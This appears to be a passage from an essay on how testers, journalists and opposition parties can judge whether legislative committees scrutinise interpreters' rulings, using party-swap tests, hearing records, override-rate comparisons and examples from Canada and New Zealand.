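Planted faults cannot test how members handle value choices. If the officer planted a ruling that gave privacy "too much" weight, members would score well by agreeing with the officer and look incompetent if they disagreed, even though deciding how much weight privacy deserves is the legislature's job.

Testers can still look for signs that members' votes don't depend on the ruling. They could give members two versions of the call-records dispute that differ only in which party passed the law. If 60% of members would override when their own party passed it and 20% when their rivals did, loyalty explains much of the vote. Testers could also ask factual questions before the vote, such as whether the records kept under the law include what callers said. Members who get these wrong may have a defensible view about privacy, but they haven't applied it to this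 law.

### Signs in committee records

Outsiders will seldom see the test results as they come in, but journalists and opposition parties can look for the following signs in a committee's ordinary records.

| Record | Rubber-stamp deference | Uninformed reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at hearings | Few, and none about a particular paragraph | About the news or party policy, not the ruling |
| Written reasons | Repeat the interpreter's own summary | Name no paragraph, or misdescribe the ruling |
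| Checkers' objections | Receive no answer | Make no difference to the vote |
| Timing | The deadline passes without a vote | The vote follows a shocking event |
| Which rulings members override | None, even when independent lawyers confirm a mistake | Mostly those that went against the majority's own laws |

An example of the first sign comes from Canada. A columnist at The Logic, who had watched MPs question central bankers since 2000, described a hearing of about two hours at which the MPs asked only a handful of questions about a recent interest rate cut. This is weak evidence about one hearing, and the MPs may have thought the cut was obviously right, but years of similar hearings would be harder to excuse.

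Anyone with the records can test whether objections influence the legislature by comparing override rates. Suppose checkers raised a specific, confirmed objection to 40 rulings, and the legislature overrode 6 of them. It also examined 60 other rulings and overrode 9. Both rates are 15%, so the objections seem to have had no influence. If the disputes were about misreadings, this suggests that the legislature's reversals were uninformed, even though 15 overrides could look like healthy scrutiny.

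Disagreeing with advice is not itself a bad sign. New Zealand's committees rejected many of the Attorney-General's reports but sometimes answered their arguments. One, for example, replied that supervising offenders was rehabilitation, not punishment. An observer doesn't need to decide who was right to check whether such a reply addresses the objection.

Committees will learn what observers look for. Staff could have an AI system write forty searching questions in a minute, and members could read them out without caring about the answers. Some records are harder to fake, such as a request for a source that the clerk could not find, or verdicts that members wrote down before the discussion and later had to admit were wrong.
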